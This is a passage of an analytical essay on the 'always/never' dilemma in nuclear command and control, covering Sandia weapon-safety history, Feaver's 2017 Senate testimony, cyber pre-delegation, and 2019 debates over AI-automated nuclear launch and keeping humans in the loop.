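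Much of this resistance arose because the retrofits competed with new weapons for money and attention, and had little to do with whether a retrofitted bomb would work on a valid order. In a similar dispute in the 1980s, safety experts wanted the W-88 warhead for Trident submarine missiles to use an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. The Navy refused, Burr writes, because the extra weight would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it carried. Range and numbers are military advantages, but a missile with slightly less range can still work every time. Calling every such objection a defence of "always" makes the dilemma look more severe than it is.

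The armed services did not always put readiness first, either. For years the Navy's safety specialists insisted that weapons for Navy deployment have a removable component that the local commander could keep until the weapon was needed. Stevens says the delay in putting it back eventually became intolerable for submarine missiles. The Navy gave up its own safeguard on those missiles because it did conflict with the "always" requirement.

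### The film and Schlosser's book

In 2010 Sandia completed a documentary about this history, *Always/Never: The Quest for Safety, Control & Survivability*. The filmmaker, Dan Curry, drew on 42 participants, including Sagan, former defense secretaries, Sandia engineers and critics of nuclear weapons. The 143-minute film became public in December 2014, after a release under the Freedom of Information Act. Sandia Lab News later announced in *Always/Never documentary tells story of nuclear weapon safety, security* that it was on YouTube.

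Sandia National Laboratories explained the film's title as a summary of what policymakers had wanted from the weapons. It used the phrase by name but gave no source for it. The film covers much more than warhead design. Its last part, "Ensuring Always", deals with whether American forces could survive an attack.

One of its stories shows how weak the safeguards against unauthorized use were before PALs. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, visited a base in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear weapons. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran to their aircraft without authorization. The sentry wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, according to Sandia's institutional history.

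Burr calls the film sophisticated public relations, but also richer and better than most official histories. The film puts the engineering in the context of White House decisions and disputes within the government. He objects that it softens some of the conflict. For example, the narrator says that Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, found the burned-board briefing "sobering", but Schlosser's sources remembered Cotter saying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

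The omissions about command are more serious. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Burr that most of his interview was cut. He had discussed the lack of locking codes on Minuteman missiles until 1977, the extensive pre-delegation of launch authority, and the Air Force's heavy reliance on launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. Blair concludes that command of the most destructive American forces has leaned "much more strongly toward always". He was a long-standing critic of American nuclear policy, but his examples are specific. They also concern arrangements that a safer warhead would not have changed, since a weapon can meet both 1968 limits and still sit on a missile that its crew could launch without a code from higher command.

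Schlosser's book brought the history to a much larger audience. It centers on a 1980 accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in which a worker dropped a socket that pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. The book was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for History, and American public television broadcast a documentary based on it in 2017.

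The Sandia film leaves out the Damascus accident and ends with a tribute to the safety effort, while Schlosser's subtitle refers to "the illusion of safety". The two accounts are not fully independent, because Peurifoy was an important source for both. Schlosser also interviewed Stevens at length, so his version of the retrofit dispute is closest to that of the engineers who wanted the retrofits. The officers' side appears mainly through their opponents' recollections.

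### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Sandia's version keeps "always" and the part of "never" that covers accidents, and sets numerical requirements for both. It also keeps the trade-off between them, although engineers treat it as something a better design can reduce. The film cites deterrence as the reason the country wanted weapons that always worked, but a designer can meet a reliability goal without considering the reason for it.

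Civilian control, which is central to Feaver's argument, gets the least attention in the technical writing. Donnell describes requirements as "customer-generated", and the customer for a finished weapon is the military. He starts from a presidential order but does not discuss whether elected leaders or officers should decide how much risk to accept. That omission is reasonable in an engineering paper, but a reader who knew only this account could mistake the limits of one in a million and one in a billion for technical facts. They were judgments about acceptable risk, which Walske reached partly by considering what would be politically tolerable.

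Stevens returns to the question when describing how the government reviewed weapons. The safety study groups had one civilian voting member, from the Atomic Energy Commission, and any member who was outvoted could file a minority opinion. Members filed about fifty in the first fifteen years, and more than 90% came from the civilian member.

In a review that began in 1970, the concern was that a knowledgeable crew member might launch a Polaris missile by tampering with the metal shields that protected its launch circuits. The Navy proposed some immediate fixes, and all the dissenting members withdrew their objections except Richard Shay, the civilian member. He arranged a demonstration of how easily someone could get through the shield and took the case to Walske. The Navy eventually had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars.

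Engineers had some power of their own. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead that lacked the modern safety devices, and without his signature it could not enter the stockpile. When the Air Force finally accepted PALs on its bombers and needed new cockpit control boxes, he quietly had unique-signal generators built into the boxes. He had no comparable power over weapons the armed services already held, and those did not come off alert until 1990.

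## Feaver in the Senate and in cyber policy, 2017

None of the safety devices that Peurifoy fought for could stop a president who wanted to start a nuclear war. After Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, several American senators feared that he might order a reckless attack. On 14 November Feaver testified at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The chairman, Bob Corker, said that no foreign relations committee in either chamber had met on the subject since 1976, according to the printed record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

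### Explaining the dilemma to senators

Feaver told the senators that a vulnerable arsenal could invite a first strike, and that a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization. Because either failure could be catastrophic, legislators can't simply treat "never" as the cautious option.

Feaver saw "no single optimal solution", so he warned leaders never to act as if they had solved the problem. They have at times discovered that the risk on one side was greater than they had understood, and the Cold War produced "far too many close calls". This is a good argument for regular reviews, and Feaver wanted Congress to make the Pentagon address the subject in its next Nuclear Posture Review. It is less useful for judging a particular reform, because he offers no way to tell when the country has accepted too much risk on one side.

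Feaver thinks the best reforms would give the president and advisers longer to decide, without making the arsenal unusable in a crisis. This is the closest he comes to a test for judging reforms. He suggests better communications, so that the president can reach every relevant adviser, and stronger missile defences against North Korea, so that the president can wait before reacting. Missile defence is a less straightforward example than he implies, because a rival that doubts its missiles would get through has its own "always" problem.

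Feaver read a shorter version of his written text aloud to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He kept both demands and the conflict between them, but left out the incentive to strike first, the line about there being no optimal solution, and the "paradox of control."

### Hardware, software and "wetware"

In nuclear command, Feaver argued, "hardware is trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware." By hardware he means technology such as permissive action links (PALs). Software means rules and procedures, such as those for who holds the PAL codes and who may release them. Wetware is the human element, including the reliability of the people who enforce the rules and the relations between civilian leaders and the military.

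The ranking follows from how the parts depend on one another. A lock works only if the rules limit who gets the code and officers follow those rules. Feaver says past reviews found some faulty hardware, such as gaps in communications, but more often found problems with rules and people.

One of those problems is the paradox of control. Leaders who fear unauthorized use restrict what their subordinates can do. If the restrictions keep subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates have a reason to find a workaround. The leaders may not know about the workaround or fully understand it, so they believe the system is stricter than it is.

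Suppose a crew has to complete its launch procedure within a time limit, but in exercises the code always arrives late. Someone starts keeping a copy in a drawer. The lock is still in place and the crew now passes its inspections, but the copy, like the stolen codes in the earlier worked example, could cancel most of the protection that extra locks add.

The workaround has moved the balance from "never" toward "always" without approval from anyone with the authority to decide that. Tightening the lock again may only produce a better-hidden copy. Feaver warned that subordinates could undo "radical solutions at the hardware level" in this way. He gave no specific cases, so it is hard to judge how often this happens. The idea also applies beyond nuclear weapons, since the CSIS essay on presidential launch authority lists a paradox of control among the influences on civil-military relations in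 the conventional realm.

Feaver told the senators that it had been technologically possible for decades to remove people from the launch sequence, but that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that such a system would be "foolhardy in the extreme". People introduce risks, but they can also notice that something is wrong and stop. Feaver did not mention artificial intelligence in his written or spoken statement.

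Feaver's claim about every generation may be too generous to Soviet planners. Feaver and Geers describe a Soviet system called "Dead Hand" that provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. Lewis and Tertrais say that the Soviet Union never implemented Dead Hand, and that Russia's actual system, Perimetr, needs someone to switch it on and keeps a person in the decision. If they are right, Feaver's judgment is true of the systems states built but not of every system they considered.

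People can also fail on the "always" side of the dilemma. Feaver asked whether the officers at the bottom of the chain of command would carry out a launch order, given what they now know about nuclear war. An automatic system would remove that doubt, which is its main attraction.

### A valid order from a dangerous president

The senators' main worry was a reckless but valid order, which the dilemma does not cover. Senator Tom Udall pointed out that Air Force rules require two people for a nuclear launch, and that the president is the only exception in the chain of command. He asked the witnesses whether someone else, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike.

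Feaver replied that such a law would raise constitutional questions and that Congress should avoid a fix that undermined deterrence. He also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to distinguish between two situations. In the first, officers wake the president to report incoming missiles. The president has minutes to decide, and the system would carry out the order. In the second, the president wakes the officers in a rage. The president then needs many people to cooperate, and they would ask why.

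This distinction weakens the case against requiring a second signature. The usual argument for leaving the decision to one person is that there is no time to consult anyone else, which doesn't apply when the president starts the conversation. A rule limited to such cases would do very little harm to the always side of the dilemma. Feaver preferred to rely on the officers' questions.

Officers must refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, who headed US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, said that if those questions had left him in doubt about an order's legality, he would have told the president that he was not ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said that he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that the president could presumably tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply, and could replace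 either of them if that failed.

Senator Marco Rubio worried about the opposite danger, that "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command would disobey any order they disagreed with. Refusing an illegal order protects the never side, but refusing a legal order because it seems unwise is an always failure. Yet neither Kehler nor McKeon could state a precise legal test for whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. In practice, the distinction depends on the judgment of a few senior officers and their lawyers, which is what Feaver means by "wetware".

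The Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reported that all three witnesses pointed to existing safeguards and urged Congress to be careful about changing them. At the hearing, the dilemma served mostly as an argument for caution about change, although it supports caution about the existing arrangements just as much.

### Civilian control as a third demand

A month earlier, on 16 October 2017, the Carnegie Endowment had announced Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), which compares cyber conflict with fourteen historical cases. Feaver and Kenneth Geers wrote the chapter on pre-delegation. They had published an earlier version of it in a 2014 collection from the Naval Postgraduate School, so the argument predates the Senate testimony.

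Feaver and Geers describe a trilemma in which the third requirement, beside "always" and "never", is "the highest level of civilian control", far beyond what conventional weapons require. This requirement resembles "never", which already forbids officers to act without authority, but pre-delegation shows why the two are separate.

In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was clearly no time for the president to decide. From his administration through Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders had the authority to launch. A general who fired under such an authorization would have met both the always and the never demand, but no civilian would have decided on that particular attack. Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an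 attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

Feaver and Geers nevertheless think pre-delegation preserves more civilian control than the alternatives. Presidential succession could be too slow, and few of the officials in line would know the war plans. Under "devolution", command passes to the defense secretary and then to senior officers, and several people might believe they were in charge as communications failed and returned. With pre-delegation, a president can make the instructions as narrow as he likes and take back control once he can reach the forces again. Civilians would have less control than if the president were giving orders by telephone, but possibly more than if he died without having pre-delegated.

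How well that control works depends on the instructions the president signed. Under a plan called Furtherance, the president's death or disappearance could in some circumstances lead to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a response against only one of the two countries and keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Until then, a commander who followed his instructions exactly might have destroyed a country that had not attacked.

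### How much carries over to cyber weapons

Feaver and Geers see three similarities between nuclear and cyber attacks: speed, surprise and the need for specialists. Malicious code can do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence. If only the top leaders could authorize a response, the defence would probably be "impotent". They add that the short time available makes some automation inevitable, especially in defending networks.

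A month after the book's publication, Feaver told the Senate that automatic nuclear launch would be foolhardy. The two positions are consistent because a program that wrongly blocks harmless data may cause an outage, which technicians can fix, while a nuclear launch can't be undone.

Feaver and Geers conclude in their chapter that cyber attacks do not pose the always/never dilemma, because they do not, "at least not yet", threaten the country's existence. That seems too strict. A cyber commander still needs authority quickly, and leaders still want to prevent unauthorized attacks, so the two demands can conflict. But with less at stake, the country does not need near-certainty that both will be met. Elsewhere in the chapter, they say only that the dilemma will not apply "quite like" it does to nuclear weapons, which is easier to defend.

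Both demands are less strict when the effects of an attack can be reversed. Feaver and Geers note that the effects of cyber attacks are often temporary and that victims can sometimes undo them quickly. If technicians can restore a wrongly disabled server in an afternoon, the country can accept "rarely" in place of "never". It can also wait for a political decision, because it loses less while it waits. But some damage is permanent. Feaver and Geers cite a test in which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory hacked into a replica of a power plant's control system and made a generator destroy itself.

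Secrecy changes the reason for the "always" side. A nuclear arsenal deters because other countries know about it. Governments keep cyber weapons secret because describing one helps the target find and repair the weakness it exploits, but a secret weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't suspect it exists. The chapter therefore bases its case for readiness mainly on stopping damage to networks and only slightly on deterrence.

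Secrecy also makes the "never" side harder to enforce. An unauthorized nuclear explosion would be obvious, but leaders might never learn of an unauthorized cyber operation. Attackers can also hide their identity, so a commander with advance permission to retaliate might hit the wrong country while following instructions exactly. Feaver and Geers treat this uncertainty about who attacked as a major reason for caution, since "Ballistic missiles have a return address" and many cyber attacks do not.

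Obsolescence weakens the analogy most. The most advanced cyber attacks exploit a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw known only to the attacker. Once the target finds and repairs the flaw, the attack stops working, and no backup communications link can restore it. The owner of such a weapon may therefore have a reason to use it early, even without a threat of attack. Preparation time also keeps cyber weapons from meeting the "always" requirement. The chapter cites former CIA director Michael Hayden, who argued that a president can order the bombing of a factory at any time, while a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years to prepare.

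Feaver and Geers apply the idea of obsolescence to rules rather than weapons, warning that technology changes so fast that an authority granted today may not be valid tomorrow. According to Perkovich and Levite, in *Conclusions*, a principal value of analogies is to clarify features of cyber capabilities, and the nuclear comparison does this best where nuclear and cyber capabilities differ.

Given these differences, Feaver and Geers expect any advance authority given to cyber commanders to be mostly defensive, because a defender can block malicious data without knowing who sent it. For example, after malicious code entered US Central Command's networks from a flash drive in 2008, the Pentagon banned such drives worldwide, although it could not establish exactly who was responsible.

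Cyber commanders also have a range of responses with no close nuclear equivalent. They can discard hostile traffic, stop one malicious process on the attacking computer, or shut the whole machine down. Leaders can ease the trade-off by delegating the mildest response and keeping the others for themselves.

### The phrase in public commentary

In *Pressing the Button*, published on the national security website War on the Rocks on 24 April 2019, Lewis and Tertrais use the dilemma to introduce their comparison of the nine nuclear-armed countries. They define it to mean that weapons should "always" launch when a legitimate authority orders it, but "never" without a legal order.

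That wording is contradictory in the case that worried the senators. If a president orders an illegal attack, the weapons should launch because a legitimate authority gave the order, but they should not launch because the order is illegal. Feaver avoids the contradiction by speaking of "unauthorized" use, although this leaves open whether a president can authorize something illegal.

The three texts compare as follows on the five elements.

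| Element | Feaver's testimony | Feaver and Geers | Lewis and Tertrais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side | High assurance of a credible strike capability, even after an attack | Nuclear weapons available even after a surprise attack; in cyber conflict, a fast defence | Launch whenever a legitimate authority orders it |
| Never side | High assurance against accidental or unauthorized use | The same for nuclear weapons; more tolerance of error in cyber conflict | No launch without a legal order, and no accidents |
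| Trade-off | Measures for one side can weaken the other | The same, with civilian control as a third demand | The two goals are in tension |
| Reason for the always side | Deterrence, and removing the incentive to strike first | An enemy could cut leaders off from the forces; in cyber conflict, damage spreads quickly | The credibility of deterrence |
| Who strikes the balance | Civilian and military leaders, with oversight by Congress | Political leaders, who set the terms of any delegation | Each state; in the United States, Congress could require consultation |

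All three texts keep the five elements for nuclear weapons, and they disagree most clearly about the last one. Feaver wanted Congress to oversee the system but warned against legislating any particular fix. Lewis and Tertrais, by contrast, propose that Congress try to compel the president, when time permits, to confer with the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before using nuclear weapons. The "always" side of the dilemma would lose almost nothing, because the requirement would lapse in an emergency, but none of the three advisers could veto the president's decision.

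## AI in nuclear command: two opposed arguments of 2019

Lewis and Tertrais wanted the president to consult more people before using nuclear weapons, at least when time allowed. Four months later, on the same website, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system, based on artificial intelligence, to direct its nuclear response in a crisis where even the president might not have time to decide. Both men taught nuclear strategy and command to military students.

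Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green took a much more cautious view in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (December 2019). They had discussed a draft at a workshop in January 2018, so it did not begin as a reply. Both texts predict that automation will appeal to a country that doubts it could retaliate after a surprise attack. They differ on whether the United States has good reason for that doubt, and on how far anyone should rely on a machine to remove it.

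### The case for a faster response

Lowther and McGiffin begin with the shrinking warning time before an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. A RAND engineer they quote thinks that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, may leave only six minutes. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar.

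Their next premise is that deterrence requires an adversary to believe that the United States will detect an attack and answer it with a devastating one. The command system must therefore work "in all hazards, under all stressors, and in a timely manner", which is a full statement of the always side. If missiles could arrive before the president gave an order, an adversary might expect to escape retaliation.

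Lowther and McGiffin then consider three remedies that do not involve AI, and find serious drawbacks in each:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles around on roads and railways. It would still have to absorb the first strike.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike.
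- It could place missiles near Russia and China, so that they faced equally short warning and had a reason to negotiate.

Their fourth option is automation. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and direct the forces to carry it out.

In *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described this option as giving AI "control over the launch button". The description is fair, but Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the option than it suggests. They wrote that the choice between the remedies was "not our primary concern", and that AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree".

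Their argument is weakest where it moves from short warning to the need for an immediate response. Deterrence requires retaliation after an attack, but the retaliation does not have to begin before the first missile lands. If enough submarines survive at sea, the president or a successor can wait to find out what happened. Short warning matters most for the leaders, bases and communications that an enemy could destroy in those few minutes.

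The phrase "always/never" does not appear in the article, and Lowther and McGiffin use "dilemma" to mean the shortage of time. They mention employing the arsenal "safely and securely", and they note that American leaders kept people in the decision because a system failure would be so serious. But they never ask how often their own system might fire at a false alarm. The article does not count as a paraphrased use of the dilemma, because they state the "always" demand in full and only hint at the "never" demand.

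### O'Brien's objections

O'Brien (2019) replied in September, in *Whither Skynet?*, by examining the new Russian weapons one at a time. The Avangard, a glider carried into space by a ballistic missile, is slower over a long route than an ordinary missile warhead, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, can't reach a command base in Nebraska and probably couldn't get close enough to Washington. It could destroy a submarine base, but some American missile submarines are always at sea.

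O'Brien accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast threaten Washington, but replies that Soviet submarines, potentially dozens of them, could have fired such missiles during the Cold War. He does not discuss the hypersonic cruise missile behind the six-minute figure, a weapon that Lowther and McGiffin said adversaries were still developing. His reply therefore weakens the claim that warning time has already collapsed, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse.

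O'Brien's objection about data would hold even if warning time collapsed. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but O'Brien points out that a Go program always has the position of every stone. In a crisis, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and in a war it would attack the sensors and the links that carry their data. An automated system that stops whenever its data become unclear may fail during the attack it was built for, while one that carries on may act on false information. O'Brien doesn't mention the always/never dilemma, but this is the same trade-off.

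He does want AI to help intelligence analysts. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and other photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Software that connected them sooner would have warned leaders who were planning to bomb and invade the island, without needing the power to launch weapons.

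O'Brien recommends protecting the leaders themselves with mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. He also suggests giving submarine crews letters of last resort, as Britain does, which would not depend on fragile warning data.

### Manual and automatic modes

Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin explained their system in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. It would work as follows:

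1. In peacetime, the president and advisers go through possible attacks and choose a response to each.
2. Several algorithms of different designs examine the warning data. If they disagree, a person has to step in.
3. In manual mode, the system shows the president the earlier choice that best fits the attack, and the president decides.
4. In automatic mode, the system itself matches the attack to the closest earlier choice and authorizes the response.

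In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

Manual mode is much easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin say that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. Thinking through the choices beforehand would probably help, with or without AI.

Automatic mode widens the "never" requirement to cover launches caused by false alarms. A president who orders an attack because of a false alarm has still given a valid order. But choosing a response to a Russian attack in advance does not authorize a response to a faulty sensor. If the system launches in response to a false alarm, the launch is an accident, even if every component worked as designed.

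The rule that the algorithms must agree offers more protection if they draw on independent data. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the present system checks infrared satellite data against long-range radar, which detects missiles by different physical means. Three algorithms that read the same satellite data would offer much less protection, since one bad signal could mislead them all. The rule also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because any disagreement returns the decision to a person with only minutes to make it.

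Lowther and McGiffin cite a precedent for automatic use. Early B-52 bombers carried a device designed to detonate their bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. They call such systems "fail-fatal", the reverse of Feaver's "fail impotent".

### Where automation helps and where it adds risk

Horowitz and colleagues use the phrase "always-never dilemma" and credit Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, repeating his view that the military can't meet both demands. They do not mention that Sagan credited Feaver. They define the dilemma as requiring nuclear organizations to always be ready to launch "at a moment's notice", which makes speed part of the "always" side. A country such as China, which according to Narang does not need to retaliate immediately, would therefore gain less from automation.

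They mostly use "automation" to mean older systems that follow if-then rules written by people. They judged machine learning too immature for nuclear operations because an adversary can fool it with misleading inputs or corrupt its training data. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* still lists vulnerability to manipulated inputs and the complete lack of data from real nuclear wars as barriers. It also cites legal and diplomatic limits on autonomous launch decisions.

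Rule-based automation already helps the "always" side. In 1968 the US Strategic Air Command began using a system that, once a person had started it, could transmit an order even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Automation may also help the "never" side, because if forces can carry out an order faster, the president can take longer to decide whether to give it.

After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think they were comfortable doing so partly because automatic retargeting could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly return to those targets by themselves if someone launches them without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a war.

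Much of the added risk comes from automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's judgment over their own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar.

In 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a screen displayed "launch". Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a screen should display "flash", which is what the satellite had measured. The operator would then need an extra moment to interpret the warning, so the wording on a screen can involve a trade-off between speed and safety.

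Better software would not fix biased data. In the 1980s the KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to warn Soviet leaders if the United States was approaching decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears.

A warning system may also seem more reliable than it is, because it can perform well through years of peace without facing the event it is supposed to recognize. No one has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack.

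### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Horowitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uncrewed vehicles. A drone with nuclear weapons could stay in the air much longer than a crewed bomber. B-2 pilots have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while drones have flown for 80. An enemy would therefore find it harder to destroy the whole force on the ground. A leader who feared a coup might also want drones, because automation would serve assertive control by leaving the weapons in the hands of fewer, trusted people.

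But a drone would have no one on board to keep physical control of the bombs. Engineers could program it to return home if it lost contact, though an enemy might then be able to disable the force by jamming its radio links. If the drone continued its mission instead, nobody could call it back. Removing the links would close off some routes for hackers but would also make recall impossible. Ordinary malfunctions are a risk too, as in 2011, when an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran and left sensitive technology in Iranian hands.

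Russia's Poseidon torpedo falls between a missile, which flies to its target automatically but cannot patrol first, and a vehicle that can patrol. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and about 57 from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, two governments might agree to end a war while the weapon was still on its way. A recall signal would reduce that danger but would make the torpedo vulnerable to hacking. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that the torpedo can choose its own target.

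They did not expect the United States to put nuclear weapons on drones. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop".

### How fear of a first strike affects the choice

The main prediction in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* is that a country will accept more risk from automation if it doubts that its forces could survive a first strike. Such a country would lose far more by missing a real attack than a country with secure forces, which can wait for better evidence because it could still retaliate after being hit.

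Horowitz and colleagues write that Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss an attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms. China has invested heavily in AI to help its forces recognize an attack sooner.

They doubt that AI itself will soon make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to find, identify, follow and destroy every missile submarine at nearly the same time, because one surviving weapon could destroy a city. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited endurance, and they can't send much data through water. But leaders who wrongly believed their forces were vulnerable might raise alert levels or delegate launch authority. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* later developed a theory linking leaders' beliefs about technological progress to the nuclear risks they will take with AI.

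Lowther and McGiffin fit this prediction rather well. They want more automation because they think American retaliation has become less certain. O'Brien does not think it has, which is largely why he rejects automated launch.

### Perimeter, the Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union offers the only historical case of a state developing something like a dead hand. Horowitz and colleagues, relying mainly on interviews with former Soviet officials, describe a system called Perimeter that would have worked roughly like this:

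1. Leaders switch it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground movement look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set period, between about fifteen minutes and an hour, launch authority passes to duty officers in a bunker.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missile silos.

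The sources disagree about how automatic Perimeter was and whether it entered service. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union studied a dead hand and perhaps developed it, but never deployed it. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said that Perimeter was active, without making clear how much it could do alone. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin quoted a description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. In a later article, they describe the loss of contact as leading to a launch and do not mention the duty officers. Lewis and Tertrais write that a person remains part of the decision. Most of this testimony would fit if the Soviet Union rejected an automatic system and replaced it with a semi-automatic one, but the evidence is too thin to be sure.

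The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which seems strange for a deterrent. According to the former officers, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. A measure that served the "always" side of the dilemma could therefore have reduced the risk of a mistaken war.

That is the best argument for a dead hand, but it does not apply well to the 2019 proposal. On this account, Perimeter would wait for explosions and then for silence from Moscow, so a false report of incoming missiles could not trigger it. Lowther and McGiffin want a system that assesses an attack and responds while the missiles are still in flight. They acknowledge that this system would go much further than Perimeter. It would also lack the delay that made the Soviet system less dangerous.

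The two texts of 2019 compare as follows on the five elements.

| Element | Horowitz and colleagues | Lowther and McGiffin |
|---|---|---|
| Always side | Ready to launch at a moment's notice | Detect, decide and respond in time, under any conditions |
| Never side | No unauthorized or accidental launch | Barely stated |
| Trade-off | Central: safety competes with military effectiveness | Admits that AI can fail, but does not weigh a false launch against a missed attack |
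| Reason for the always side | Retaliation must survive a first strike | The same, in more detail |
| Who strikes the balance | Mostly "states" and "countries", with little on who decides within them | The president, who chooses the responses in advance |

Lowther and McGiffin do better on the last element because they specify who would decide and when. In their follow-up, the president can even shift the balance during a crisis by changing the mode.

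### Do automated threats seem more credible?

A president who announced automatic mode would want the adversary to believe it. Horowitz and colleagues had doubted that convincing the adversary would be easy, since a government can't readily show a rival what its software will do. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argued in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. They had tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, reported in 2025.

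All three used an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version people kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Members of the public read one of the two versions, and members of Parliament read both in random order.

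In the first experiment, making the threat explicit raised the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56%. It lowered support for British use of missiles and aircraft from 54% to 45%. The table shows the additional effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
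|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (0.6 points) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

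In the first experiment, the researchers explicitly told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the later experiments to make the test harder. The public still found the automated threat more credible. The politicians did not, but they were less willing to defy it. They may have been less certain what a computer would do, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

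The scenarios also removed the difficulty that Horowitz had raised in 2019. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to a suspicious rival. The threat in the scenarios was also meant to protect a conquest, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. The threat of retaliation for such an attack may already be so credible that automation would add little.

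In the experiments, the always side appears as the credibility of the threat and the never side as fear of a mistaken launch. Automation increased both in each of the two public samples, which shows the trade-off. The reason for the always side is now coercion instead of deterrence, and in the scenario only Putin decides how to balance the two sides.

The accident figures measure the opinions of participants who had not seen a launch system's error rate, so they can't show whether the public was too worried or the politicians not worried enough. Those opinions could still affect a crisis, because a government that fears a mistaken launch may back down sooner. A leader who wanted to use automation to coerce a rival would then have less reason to convince that rival that the system was safe.

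## Human-in-the-loop rules and expert commentary, 2022 to 2026

A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to take part in a decision before a system acts on it. The United States had already promised to keep people in its nuclear decisions when researchers asked British participants about automated Russian threats. Several governments adopted such rules between 2022 and 2024, and experts have since disputed how much protection they give.

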